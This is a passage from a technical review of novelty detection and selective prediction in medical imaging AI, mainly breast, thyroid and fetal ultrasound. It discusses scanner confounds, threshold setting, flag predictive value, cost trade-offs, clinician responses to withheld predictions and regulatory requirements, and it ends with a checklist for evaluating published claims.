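The AUROC for score E is calculated on the assumption that the score has only two values, flagged and unflagged. If the clinic uses score S to choose which labels to review, it uses its whole review capacity on the new scanner, where 40 of the 50 labels were already correct, and reviews none of the five errors on the familiar scanner.

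The two aims are closer for unseen diseases, where any known label would be wrong and so every flag removes an error. But flagging unseen lesions does not remove the errors on known ones, and TriAug's low F1 suggests there are many. A developer who wants the system to abstain in both cases has to measure both kinds of error.

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, July 2026) shows how abstention can fail on data from another source. The researchers trained five networks on TN5000, a public set of 5,000 images of benign and malignant thyroid nodules. Their system refers an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much or if the average probability of cancer is intermediate. Otherwise it recommends for or against a fine-needle biopsy. They then applied the procedure, with the same thresholds,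 to 614 images from TN3K, another public set.

| Measure | TN5000 | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for benign against malignant | 93.8% | 78.7% |
| Images referred to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were for malignant nodules | 95.1% | 62.4% |

The system referred twice as many images, yet its remaining biopsy recommendations were much less accurate. At the stricter setting that Sadib and colleagues had originally chosen for the outside test, it referred 83.7% of the images. In TN3K, it advised against biopsy for only six images, none of which showed a malignant nodule.

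TN3K has a lower share of malignant nodules than TN5000 (38% against 71%), which alone would make biopsy recommendations less accurate. If the system had recommended biopsy for the same shares of malignant and benign nodules as on TN5000, about 83% of its recommendations on TN3K would have been for malignant ones. The further drop to 62.4% must come from other differences. One is that the researchers cropped the nodules using boxes for one dataset and detailed outlines for the other, so the study does not isolate the effect of the scanner.

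Sadib and colleagues also found that, on TN5000, uncertainty based on the largest softmax probability ranked errors better than disagreement between networks did. All images in both datasets were benign or malignant, so the study tests abstention only on known classes.

### Checks for a lesion system

A developer can use the following checks to find out how much of a detection result comes from the equipment.

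**The developer can match the scanners.** The file header usually records the machine model and often the probe. The developer counts the known and unseen lesions from each machine, then calculates AUROC using only pairs from the same machine. In the example with machines A and B, this matched AUROC would be 50%, which shows that the 80% was a scanner effect. The calculation has to exclude lesions from any machine that supplied only one group. For images from published papers, as in parts of BUS-CoT, the source matters in the same way as the machine.

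A developer can test whether the novelty score predicts the scanner by using test images of one known diagnosis, such as fibroadenoma, from two machines. The test measures the score's AUROC for separating the machines. Using one diagnosis prevents a difference in case mix from affecting the result. An AUROC near 50% is reassuring, while one far above or below 50% means the score depends on the machine or on something associated with it, such as the patient group. With 100 fibroadenomas from each machine, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. A small classifier that predicts the machine from the embedding gives an earlier warning, but the novelty score may not use the information that the classifier uses.

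The augmented version of BUS-CoT imitates 18 types of device, which makes a paired test possible. Each altered image shows the same lesion as its original, so any change in the novelty score comes from the simulated device. Real scanners may differ in ways that the simulation leaves out.

The developer covers the lesion and the tissue beneath it in every test image with a patch of the same size, then recalculates AUROC. If the detector still separates known from unseen cases, it must be using the surrounding tissue, the image texture or marks on the screen.

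**Report known diseases from a new scanner separately.** The developer leaves one machine out of training and sets the threshold to accept 95% of known lesions from the familiar machines. The results then go in four groups, as in this made-up example of the share of images flagged:

| | Familiar scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Known disease | 5% | 35% |
| Unseen disease | 30% | 60% |

Comparing only the 5% with the 60% would make the detector look twice as sensitive to new diseases as it is on a familiar scanner. The 35% should also be reported with the classifier's accuracy on those same lesions. If the classifier still labels them well, most of the flags waste a clinician's time, but if its accuracy has fallen sharply, they are useful warnings.

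### Learning only from normal scans

When a disease is too rare to provide even a small training class, another approach is to train a model only on normal scans and flag whatever does not fit. Many of these models reproduce each new image. Because they have learned only normal anatomy, they should reproduce normal scans well and abnormal ones badly, so the difference between the image and its copy can serve as an abnormality score.

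Chotzoglou and colleagues used this approach for hypoplastic left heart syndrome, in which the left side of the heart does not develop fully. They trained on 2,131 images of normal hearts. One network compressed each image into 128 numbers, and another rebuilt the image from them. A third network, the discriminator, learned to tell real images from rebuilt ones, which made the rebuilt images more realistic. The anomaly score gave more weight to differences between the original and rebuilt images in the areas that most affected the discriminator's output.

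On 93 normal and 93 abnormal images, the AUROC was 82%, compared with 71% when every pixel counted equally. But the ranking of methods depended on the test images. When a heart specialist selected the abnormal views and the researchers used one per patient, the AUROC fell to 77%, while a related model reached 89%.

At the threshold used in the 186-image test, the model flagged 82% of the abnormal images and 30% of the normal ones. If 8 in 1,000 fetuses had a heart defect and the model detected every type equally well, 10,000 scans would produce about 66 correct flags and nearly 3,000 false ones. This estimate is optimistic because many heart defects are subtler than hypoplastic left heart syndrome, which looks grossly abnormal. Some false flags occurred because the operator held the probe at a slightly wrong angle, which made the heart chambers look too short.

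Mishra, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Conditioned Diffusion Models for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used a more varied set of known images, five standard views of the fetal heart. An ordinary diffusion model might respond to one heart view by generating another, so they guided the model with a summary of the input image's features and the heart view predicted by a classifier. Given a heart image, the model should generate a similar image of the same view. Given a fetal head, it still generates a heart, and the large difference between the embeddings of the input and generated images identifies the head as unfamiliar.

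The model was trained on 5,000 heart images and tested on another 4,309, along with 3,162 images of heads, abdomens and femurs. AUROC was 77.60%, compared with 69.61% without guidance. The image features alone gave 77.40%, so the predicted view added little to AUROC, although it raised precision from 70% to 73%. None of the unfamiliar images represented a disease as such, and an AUROC of 77.60% for separating hearts from other body parts gives little reason to expect good results on similar-looking tumours.

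Olsen, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Detection of Fetal Brain Anomalies using Denoising Diffusion Models*, tested a diffusion model on actual malformations. They trained it on 13,568 normal brain images from the Danish national screening database. To score a new image, the system adds different amounts of noise, removes the noise each time and averages the results. It limits the changes to the brain area and measures how closely the average matches the original.

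The test set had 250 normal and 242 abnormal images. Overall AUROC was 62%, against 67% for an ordinary classifier trained on 250 normal and 250 abnormal images. Results varied by malformation:

| Malformation | Model of normal brains, AUROC (%) | Ordinary classifier, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing corpus callosum, the bridge between the brain's halves | 76 | 63 |
| Enlarged fluid spaces (ventriculomegaly) | 74 | 71 |
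| Spina bifida | 57 | 78 |

Olsen and colleagues selected the images automatically and did not confirm that each malformation was visible, so some of the abnormal images may have been impossible to detect. But they also compared versions of the method on a validation set that included 250 abnormal images, which a developer with no abnormal images could not do.

### When normal scans come from another hospital

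A model trained only on normal scans may also mistake a normal scan from an unfamiliar machine for an abnormal one. Saha, Mishra and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Self-supervised Normality Learning and Divergence Vector-guided Model Merging*, using fetal heart videos from five hospitals and ten ultrasound machines. They trained a separate model on normal videos at each of three British hospitals. Each model has a "student" network that receives large and small portions of a video and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives only the large ones. To check a new video, the system measures how far its clips are from their nearest neighbours among stored normal clips, and flags the video if it classes any clip as abnormal.

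To combine the three models without sharing patient data, Saha and colleagues found a central set of network weights (the geometric median). In each model, they replaced the weights that differed too much from this median, then averaged the models, giving more influence to those closest to it. They tested the merged model on 47 videos from two other hospitals, one in Australia and one in London. The videos included four heart conditions absent from the earlier tests. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages in their results.

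| Training data | Normal training videos | Abnormal videos flagged | Normal videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Radcliffe, Oxford | 8,878 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 27 |
| St George's, London | 16,074 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 27 |
| Royal Brompton, London | 1,573 | 19 of 20 | 26 of 27 |
| All three, pooled | 26,525 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 27 |
| All three, merged models | 26,525 | 14 of 20 | 2 of 27 |

The Royal Brompton model flagged almost every video, normal or not, so its 95% recall would look excellent in a test without normal videos from the new hospitals. The Oxford model accepted almost every video as normal. Either pattern could arise if the new hospitals' scores were all shifted up or down relative to a fixed cut-off. Saha and colleagues report no AUROC for these tests, so it is unclear whether the merged model ranks the videos better or just has a better-placed cut-off. With only 20 abnormal videos,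 the 95% interval for the merged model's 70% recall runs from about 46% to 88%.

### Why an abnormality flag does not identify a new subtype

A model of normal breast tissue should flag a fibroadenoma, an invasive carcinoma and a neuroendocrine carcinoma, because none of them is normal. Suppose it scores them 6, 9 and 8, and scores normal tissue 1. A threshold of 5 finds all three lesions, but no threshold separates the neuroendocrine carcinoma from both of the others, because its score lies between theirs. Every image in TriAug's test set shows a lesion, so a perfect detector of abnormality would flag all 1,521 cases without showing which 740 were of unseen types.

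Such a model could help earlier in the process by flagging a lesion the operator had overlooked. It could also prevent a lesion classifier from naming a tumour in an image that shows none. But once a radiologist has found and outlined the lesion, as in most subtype datasets, knowing that the tissue is abnormal adds little.

Even finding the abnormal area remains difficult. *A Multi-Source Ultrasound Benchmark Revealing the Limits of Contemporary Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares methods that mark abnormal pixels in thyroid, breast and liver images. The best results came from versions of PatchCore, which compares small patches of an image with stored patches from normal scans. The table gives the highest values for each dataset in per cent, with F1 measured at the threshold that maximises it.

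| Organ | Pixel AUROC | Pixel F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 82 | 40 |
| Breast | 82 | 33 |
| Liver | 83 | 18 |

The two measures differ so much because a lesion usually fills only a small part of the image. If 500 of 10,000 pixels belong to a lesion, a method that marks 60% of the lesion pixels and 10% of the rest will mark 300 lesion pixels and 950 others. Only 24% of the marked pixels are then correct, and F1 is 34%.

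A developer could instead treat the known lesion types as the "normal" images, much as Mishra and colleagues did with the five heart views. The model would learn to reproduce TriAug's eight known subtypes, and a lesion that it reproduced badly would count as unseen. This addresses the right task, but the long-tailed training data become a problem again. The model would have only about 28 training cases of the rarest subtype, so it may redraw such a lesion as a more common type and wrongly flag it as unseen. It may also reproduce an unseen carcinoma well, because the known lesions share many of its shapes and textures.

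## Setting the threshold and using the flag in the clinic

The threshold on the novelty score determines how many patients the system refers to a clinician and which errors it leaves in place.

### Choosing the threshold and testing it

The developer can choose the threshold without using any unseen lesions:

1. Compute the novelty score for every patient in the known-class validation set, and set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of them.
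2. Freeze the threshold, together with the network's weights, the settings of the score and the image preprocessing.
3. Apply the threshold to the known-class test patients and report the share accepted, both overall and for each diagnosis.
4. Apply it to the held-out diagnoses and report the share flagged for each one.
5. Report the classifier's accuracy on the accepted cases together with the share of cases referred.

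Training images are unsuitable for setting the threshold because the network has already fitted them and tends to score them as more familiar than new images. TriAug's validation set has about 390 cases, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them would flag the 19 or 20 with the highest scores. With a sample of this size, the threshold could by chance accept anywhere from about 93% to 97% of future known lesions.

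FPR95 is usually calculated with a threshold set on the known test cases themselves, so it doesn't measure whether a threshold chosen in advance would still accept 95% of known lesions in new patients. Peeters, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation*, tested this on lung CT scans. They chose two uncertainty thresholds that flagged 5% and 10% of 883 nodules from a Danish screening trial. On 374 nodules from a Dutch hospital, the same thresholds flagged 15% and 27%.

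The Dutch hospital's nodules were larger on average and more often malignant than the Danish ones, so the patients differed as well as the scans. Some of the extra flags were useful, since with the threshold that flagged 10% of the Danish nodules, the algorithm's AUROC for malignancy at the Dutch hospital was 0.62 on the flagged nodules and 0.90 on the rest. But a clinic that had planned for 10% referrals would have had nearly three times as many. A new site can reset the threshold using its own biopsied lesions, although 100 lesions would set the acceptance rate only to within about 4 percentage points.

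Developers often skip this kind of test. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI for gynaecological cancers, notes that few models have thresholds that were set in advance or tested prospectively in a clinical workflow.

The accuracy in step 5 also depends on the proportion of unseen lesions in the test set. Anudeep and Sundaresan plot error against the share of cases accepted, using equal numbers of known and unfamiliar images. On that test set, a perfect detector would refer half of the cases. In a clinic where 2% of patients have an unseen diagnosis, it would refer only 2%, and most of the remaining errors would be wrong labels for known diseases.

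### How often a flag is right

Suppose 1,000 patients have a breast lesion, and 20 of them have a diagnosis that was absent from the training data. TriAug's FPR95 of 61.54% means that the system flags 38.46% of unseen lesions at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones:

- Unseen lesions flagged: 20 × 0.3846 = 7.7
- Known lesions flagged: 980 × 0.05 = 49
- Share of flags that are right: 7.7/56.7 = 14%, or about one in seven

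The system misses the other 12 unseen lesions. The share of flags that are right, called the positive predictive value, changes greatly with how common unseen diagnoses are:

| Unseen diagnoses per 1,000 patients | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Unseen lesions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 50 | 1.5% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 7.7 | 49 | 14% | 12 |
| 100 | 38 | 45 | 46% | 62 |
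| 487, as in TriAug's test set | 187 | 26 | 88% | 299 |

If 2 in every 1,000 lesions were of an unseen type, a radiologist would review about 66 flagged lesions to find one of them. In TriAug's test set, almost nine in ten flags would be correct, because nearly half of the cases are of unseen types.

These figures assume that both published rates hold in the new population. For that, the clinic would need similar scanners, a similar mix of known diagnoses and, most importantly, a similar mix of unseen ones. TriAug's unseen cases are probably mostly cysts. If the clinic's 20 unseen lesions were rare cancers that the system flagged no more often than known lesions, only one of its 50 flags would be for an unseen lesion.

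### Who gets the false flags

A threshold that accepts 95% of known lesions overall can reject every patient with a particular diagnosis. TriAug's smallest known class probably makes up about 1% of the known cases, which would be about ten of the 980 patients in the example. All ten could be among the 49 false flags, and the system would still accept 96% of the other 970 patients.

This extreme case would be bad luck, but images from rare classes are the most likely to be falsely flagged, since Wang and colleagues found that they overlap with unfamiliar images.

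Flagging a rare lesion can still help the patient if the network would have mislabeled it, as often happens with the rarest subtypes. But if the system flags nearly every lesion of one type, the developer should state that the system does not diagnose that type, even though it is on the system's list.

Referral can also remove the cases in a rare class that the network labels correctly. Suppose the network labels three of ten phyllodes tumours correctly but with low confidence, and labels the other seven as fibroadenomas with high confidence. A confidence threshold that refers only the first three removes every correct answer. Accuracy on the accepted phyllodes tumours falls from 30% to 0%, while accuracy over all patients may rise. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found in practice that referring more cases could lower accuracy for the groups on which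 a model already did worst.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, report a similar problem in intensive care. They trained models to identify 25 conditions from patient records and chest X-rays. Withholding their main model's uncertain predictions lowered its AUROC from 0.739 on all cases to an average of 0.705. They attribute this to poor calibration within individual conditions, especially under-represented ones.

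Giving rare positive cases more weight in training raised the second figure to 0.764, although the overall calibration error more than doubled. A system with a good average calibration error can therefore still refer the wrong patients. Results varied widely, and the task differs from breast ultrasound because one patient can have several of the conditions at once.

### One threshold or several

A developer could try to protect rare classes by giving each class its own threshold, chosen to accept 95% of that class's validation cases. But the true class of a new lesion is unknown, so the system has to use the threshold for the class it predicts. If it labels a phyllodes tumour as a fibroadenoma, the tumour still gets the fibroadenoma threshold.

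The larger difficulty is that some classes have few validation cases. If TriAug's smallest class has four, the loosest threshold available is the highest of their four scores. On average, that threshold accepts 4/5 = 80% of new lesions from the class, but the true share could plausibly be from 40% to 99%. For the highest score to give a threshold that accepts 95% on average, the class needs at least 19 cases. The largest class has about 192 validation cases, enough to keep the true share between roughly 92% and 98% when the target is 95%.

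Pooling several rare classes under one threshold gives a steadier estimate, but it assumes their scores have similar distributions. Cross-validation can supply more scores for each class, though they come from models that differ slightly from the final one.

A looser threshold for rare classes also leaves more unseen lesions unflagged when the classifier gives them a rare label. Miao and colleagues note that networks trained on long-tailed data often put unfamiliar images into the common classes, where the looser threshold would not apply. The number of extra misses may therefore be small. A developer can check whether this holds for breast ultrasound by counting how many held-out lesions get common labels and how many get rare ones.

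### Weighing the errors

Accepting 95% of known lesions is a convention, and a clinic may do better with another figure. To choose one, it can add up the costs at each threshold:

cost = r × flags + m × missed unseen malignancies + b × missed unseen benign lesions + w × wrong subtypes

The last term counts known lesions that the system accepts and labels wrongly. If one review by a second reader has weight r = 1, the other weights are measured in reviews. An unnecessary referral therefore has weight 1, or more if it leads to a biopsy the patient did not need.

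The next table covers 10,000 patients, of whom 50 have an unseen malignancy and 150 an unseen benign lesion. The middle row's total of 123 missed unseen lesions follows from TriAug's FPR95. The split between malignant and benign, the other two rows, and the wrong subtypes are invented.

| Known lesions accepted | Flags | Unseen malignancies missed | Unseen benign lesions missed | Wrong subtypes shown |
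|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 130 | 46 | 122 | 2,880 |
| 95% | 567 | 35 | 88 | 2,650 |
| 80% | 2,090 | 20 | 50 | 1,900 |

With b = 1 throughout, the total costs are:

| Cost of a missed unseen malignancy (m) | Cost of a wrong subtype (w) | Accept 99% | Accept 95% | Accept 80% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 1,460 | 1,620 | 2,730 | 99% |
| 60 | 0.1 | 3,300 | 3,020 | 3,530 | 95% |
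| 200 | 0.1 | 9,740 | 7,920 | 6,330 | 80% |
| 20 | 1 | 4,052 | 4,005 | 4,440 | 95% |

Moving from 95% to 80% adds 1,523 reviews and finds 15 more unseen cancers. Subtracting the savings on benign lesions and wrong subtypes leaves 94 reviews per extra cancer found, so the move is worthwhile if the clinic considers avoiding a missed cancer worth more than 94 reviews. If unseen cancers were half as common, finding each extra one would take about twice as many reviews.

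The last row shows that wrong subtypes can determine the result, even though they have little to do with unseen diseases. They far outnumber missed unseen lesions, so a small change in the penalty for each one shifts the total considerably.

The cost of a missed lesion also depends on the label it gets:

| Unseen lesion | Labelled benign | Labelled malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | The patient may go home with an untreated cancer | A biopsy follows, and the pathologist can find the true subtype |
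| Benign | The name is wrong, usually with little harm | The patient may have an unnecessary biopsy |

Most of the danger is in the top left cell, so a clinic could use a stricter threshold when the classifier gives a benign label and a looser one when it gives a malignant label. Two thresholds are much easier to estimate than eight because each uses many validation cases. Atypical hyperplasia fits neither row and needs its own penalty.

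Another option is to train the classifier to refer cases to a clinician, which is called learned deferral. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compares this approach with uncertainty thresholds on both familiar and shifted data. Learned deferral can account for how harmful different mistakes are on known diagnoses. But its training cases include no unseen lesions, so training doesn't directly teach the classifier to refer them.

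### What should happen after a flag

When the system flags a lesion, it should not show a subtype. A label such as "fibroadenoma, uncertain" would still suggest an answer, which is always wrong for a lesion of an unseen type. The probability of malignancy is doubtful too, because it comes from the same network.

Next, a second reader should assess the images before seeing any output from the system. In the first example, sending every flagged patient straight to biopsy would mean 57 biopsies per 1,000 patients to find about eight unseen diagnoses, some of them benign.

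The second reader's contribution depends on how suspicious the lesion already looks. If the first radiologist rated it "probably benign", as happened to the girl in Togo, the flag is a reason to reconsider whether to do a biopsy. If a biopsy is already planned, doctors can respond to the flag by taking a core needle sample and telling the pathologist that the lesion may be an unusual type, which makes immunohistochemistry more likely. A flag should never be a reason to cancel a biopsy that the images otherwise justify.

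The absence of a flag is weak evidence that a lesion is of a known type. In the example with 20 unseen diagnoses per 1,000 patients, the system leaves 931 known lesions and 12 unseen ones unflagged, so an unflagged patient's chance of having an unseen diagnosis falls from 2.0% to 1.3%. The label may also be wrong, given TriAug's low F1 on known lesions. An unflagged "fibroadenoma" should therefore get the same assessment as it would without the detector, and the screen should not mark it as confirmed.

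### How clinicians respond when the system withholds its answer

Calculations like these assume that a clinician who gets no answer from the system decides as well as one who never had a system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician decided how to treat nine patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of them.

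The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group saw all of the model's predictions. In place of each wrong prediction, the second group saw a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table gives results for the conditions on which the model was wrong or deferred.

| Setting | Correct treatment decisions | Untreated when treatment was needed | Treated when it was not needed |
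|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought overtreatment back to its original level, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the condition was present, so a short explanation did not prevent the effect. The increase in untreated patients was 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used clinical decision support before and 13 among the others, but the study was too small to test this difference formally.

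In breast ultrasound, the same response would mean sending home a patient whose lesion the system had flagged. The risk may be smaller there because a flagged lesion gets no label, whereas these clinicians often saw predictions for the patient's other conditions. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation study in which withholding the whole answer reduced the harm from incorrect AI predictions. They also decided which of their own model's predictions to withhold by checking them against the true diagnoses, so the selection was far more accurate than a real novelty score could achieve.

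The closest ultrasound evidence concerns ovarian tumours. In *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues (2025) collected 66 examiners' assessments of 2,660 patients from 19 centres, then simulated two ways of deciding which patients to refer to an expert. In the first, which is current practice, a non-expert refers a patient when the lesion looks malignant or the diagnosis is uncertain. In the second, the non-expert and the AI each classify the lesion as benign or malignant, and an expert settles any disagreement.

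| Strategy | Patients referred to an expert | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 52% | 73.82% | 87.94% |
| Non-expert with AI | 19% | 85.81% | 85.08% |

The second strategy found more cancers with 63% fewer referrals, but had a slightly higher rate of false alarms. It refers a patient only when the examiner and the AI disagree, so it misses an unseen type of cancer that looks benign to both. The simulation also used decisions the examiners had already made, so it could not show whether the AI would change them.

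*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* describes a study in which eight radiologists assessed cases first alone and then with the system's risk estimates, to measure how much the system helped them tell benign from malignant lesions. Neither ultrasound study was designed to measure what readers do when a system withholds its answer because a lesion looks unfamiliar. A trial of this would need one arm without AI, one with every label shown and one with flags, and would have to count the patients with cancer who were sent home in each.

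### Declared limits and monitoring

The official rules closest to this problem are general. The US FDA regulation 21 CFR 892.2060 covers software that helps characterise lesions as suspicious for cancer. It requires the labelling to describe the intended patients, the compatible imaging equipment and the device's limitations, including situations where it may fail. The labelling must also summarise test results by relevant factors such as lesion characteristics and equipment. Under 21 CFR Part 803, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

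In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) requires instructions for use to state warnings and limitations (Annex I). It also requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime (Article 83). For systems classed as high-risk, the AI Act (2024/1689) requires human oversight, a plan for monitoring the system after its release, and instructions that describe foreseeable circumstances in which use may endanger health.

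These provisions do not address diagnoses absent from the training data, so they neither require a novelty score nor set a minimum detection rate for such diagnoses. Under the general duty to declare limits, a manufacturer could still list every known diagnosis with its number of training patients, and every held-out diagnosis with the share of cases that the system flagged.

The share of patients flagged is the easiest figure to monitor, because it needs no biopsy results. If the system flags 150 of 1,000 patients instead of the expected 57, the scanner, the patients or the software has probably changed. A normal flag rate does not show that the system still catches unseen diseases, so the clinic also has to record every biopsy that returns a diagnosis outside the known list and check whether the system flagged it. The detection rate estimated from these biopsies may still be imprecise after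 a year. If the system flagged 8 of 20 such lesions, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Biopsy records also leave out patients who had no biopsy because their lesion looked benign, so the clinic needs follow-up scans or later cancer records to find those misses.

### A checklist for published claims

| What to check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Did the developers keep the unseen diagnoses out of training, pretraining and tuning? | They chose the method on the same lesions they used to test it |
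| Did they split the data by patient and remove duplicates? | The network recognises a patient or image it has already seen |
| Do they report each unseen diagnosis separately, with a confidence interval? | Good results on cysts hide missed cancers |
| Do they separate unseen diseases from photographs and corrupted images? | An easy average hides a failure, as with MARVEL's FPR95 of 21.11% overall and 91.15% on unseen retinal diseases |
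| Do they say which group counts as positive in FPR95? | Readers compare two different measures under one name |
| Did they compare known and unseen lesions from the same scanners? | The detector recognises the machine and not the disease |
| Did they use the same novelty score for every training method? | The training gets credit for an improvement that came from the score |
| Did they repeat the training with different random seeds and patient splits? | A lucky run passes for a better method |
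| Did they fix the threshold before the test and try it at another hospital? | The referral rate rises in use, as it did for Peeters and colleagues |
| Do they report false flags for each known diagnosis? | The system refers nearly every patient with a rare known disease |
| Do they give accuracy on accepted cases together with the share referred? | The system looks accurate because it refers most of the difficult cases |
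| Do they calculate the share of correct flags at a realistic prevalence? | A test set that is half unseen makes flags look far more reliable than they would be in a clinic |
| Did they test clinicians using the flags? | The claim assumes that a withheld answer does not affect the clinician's decision |
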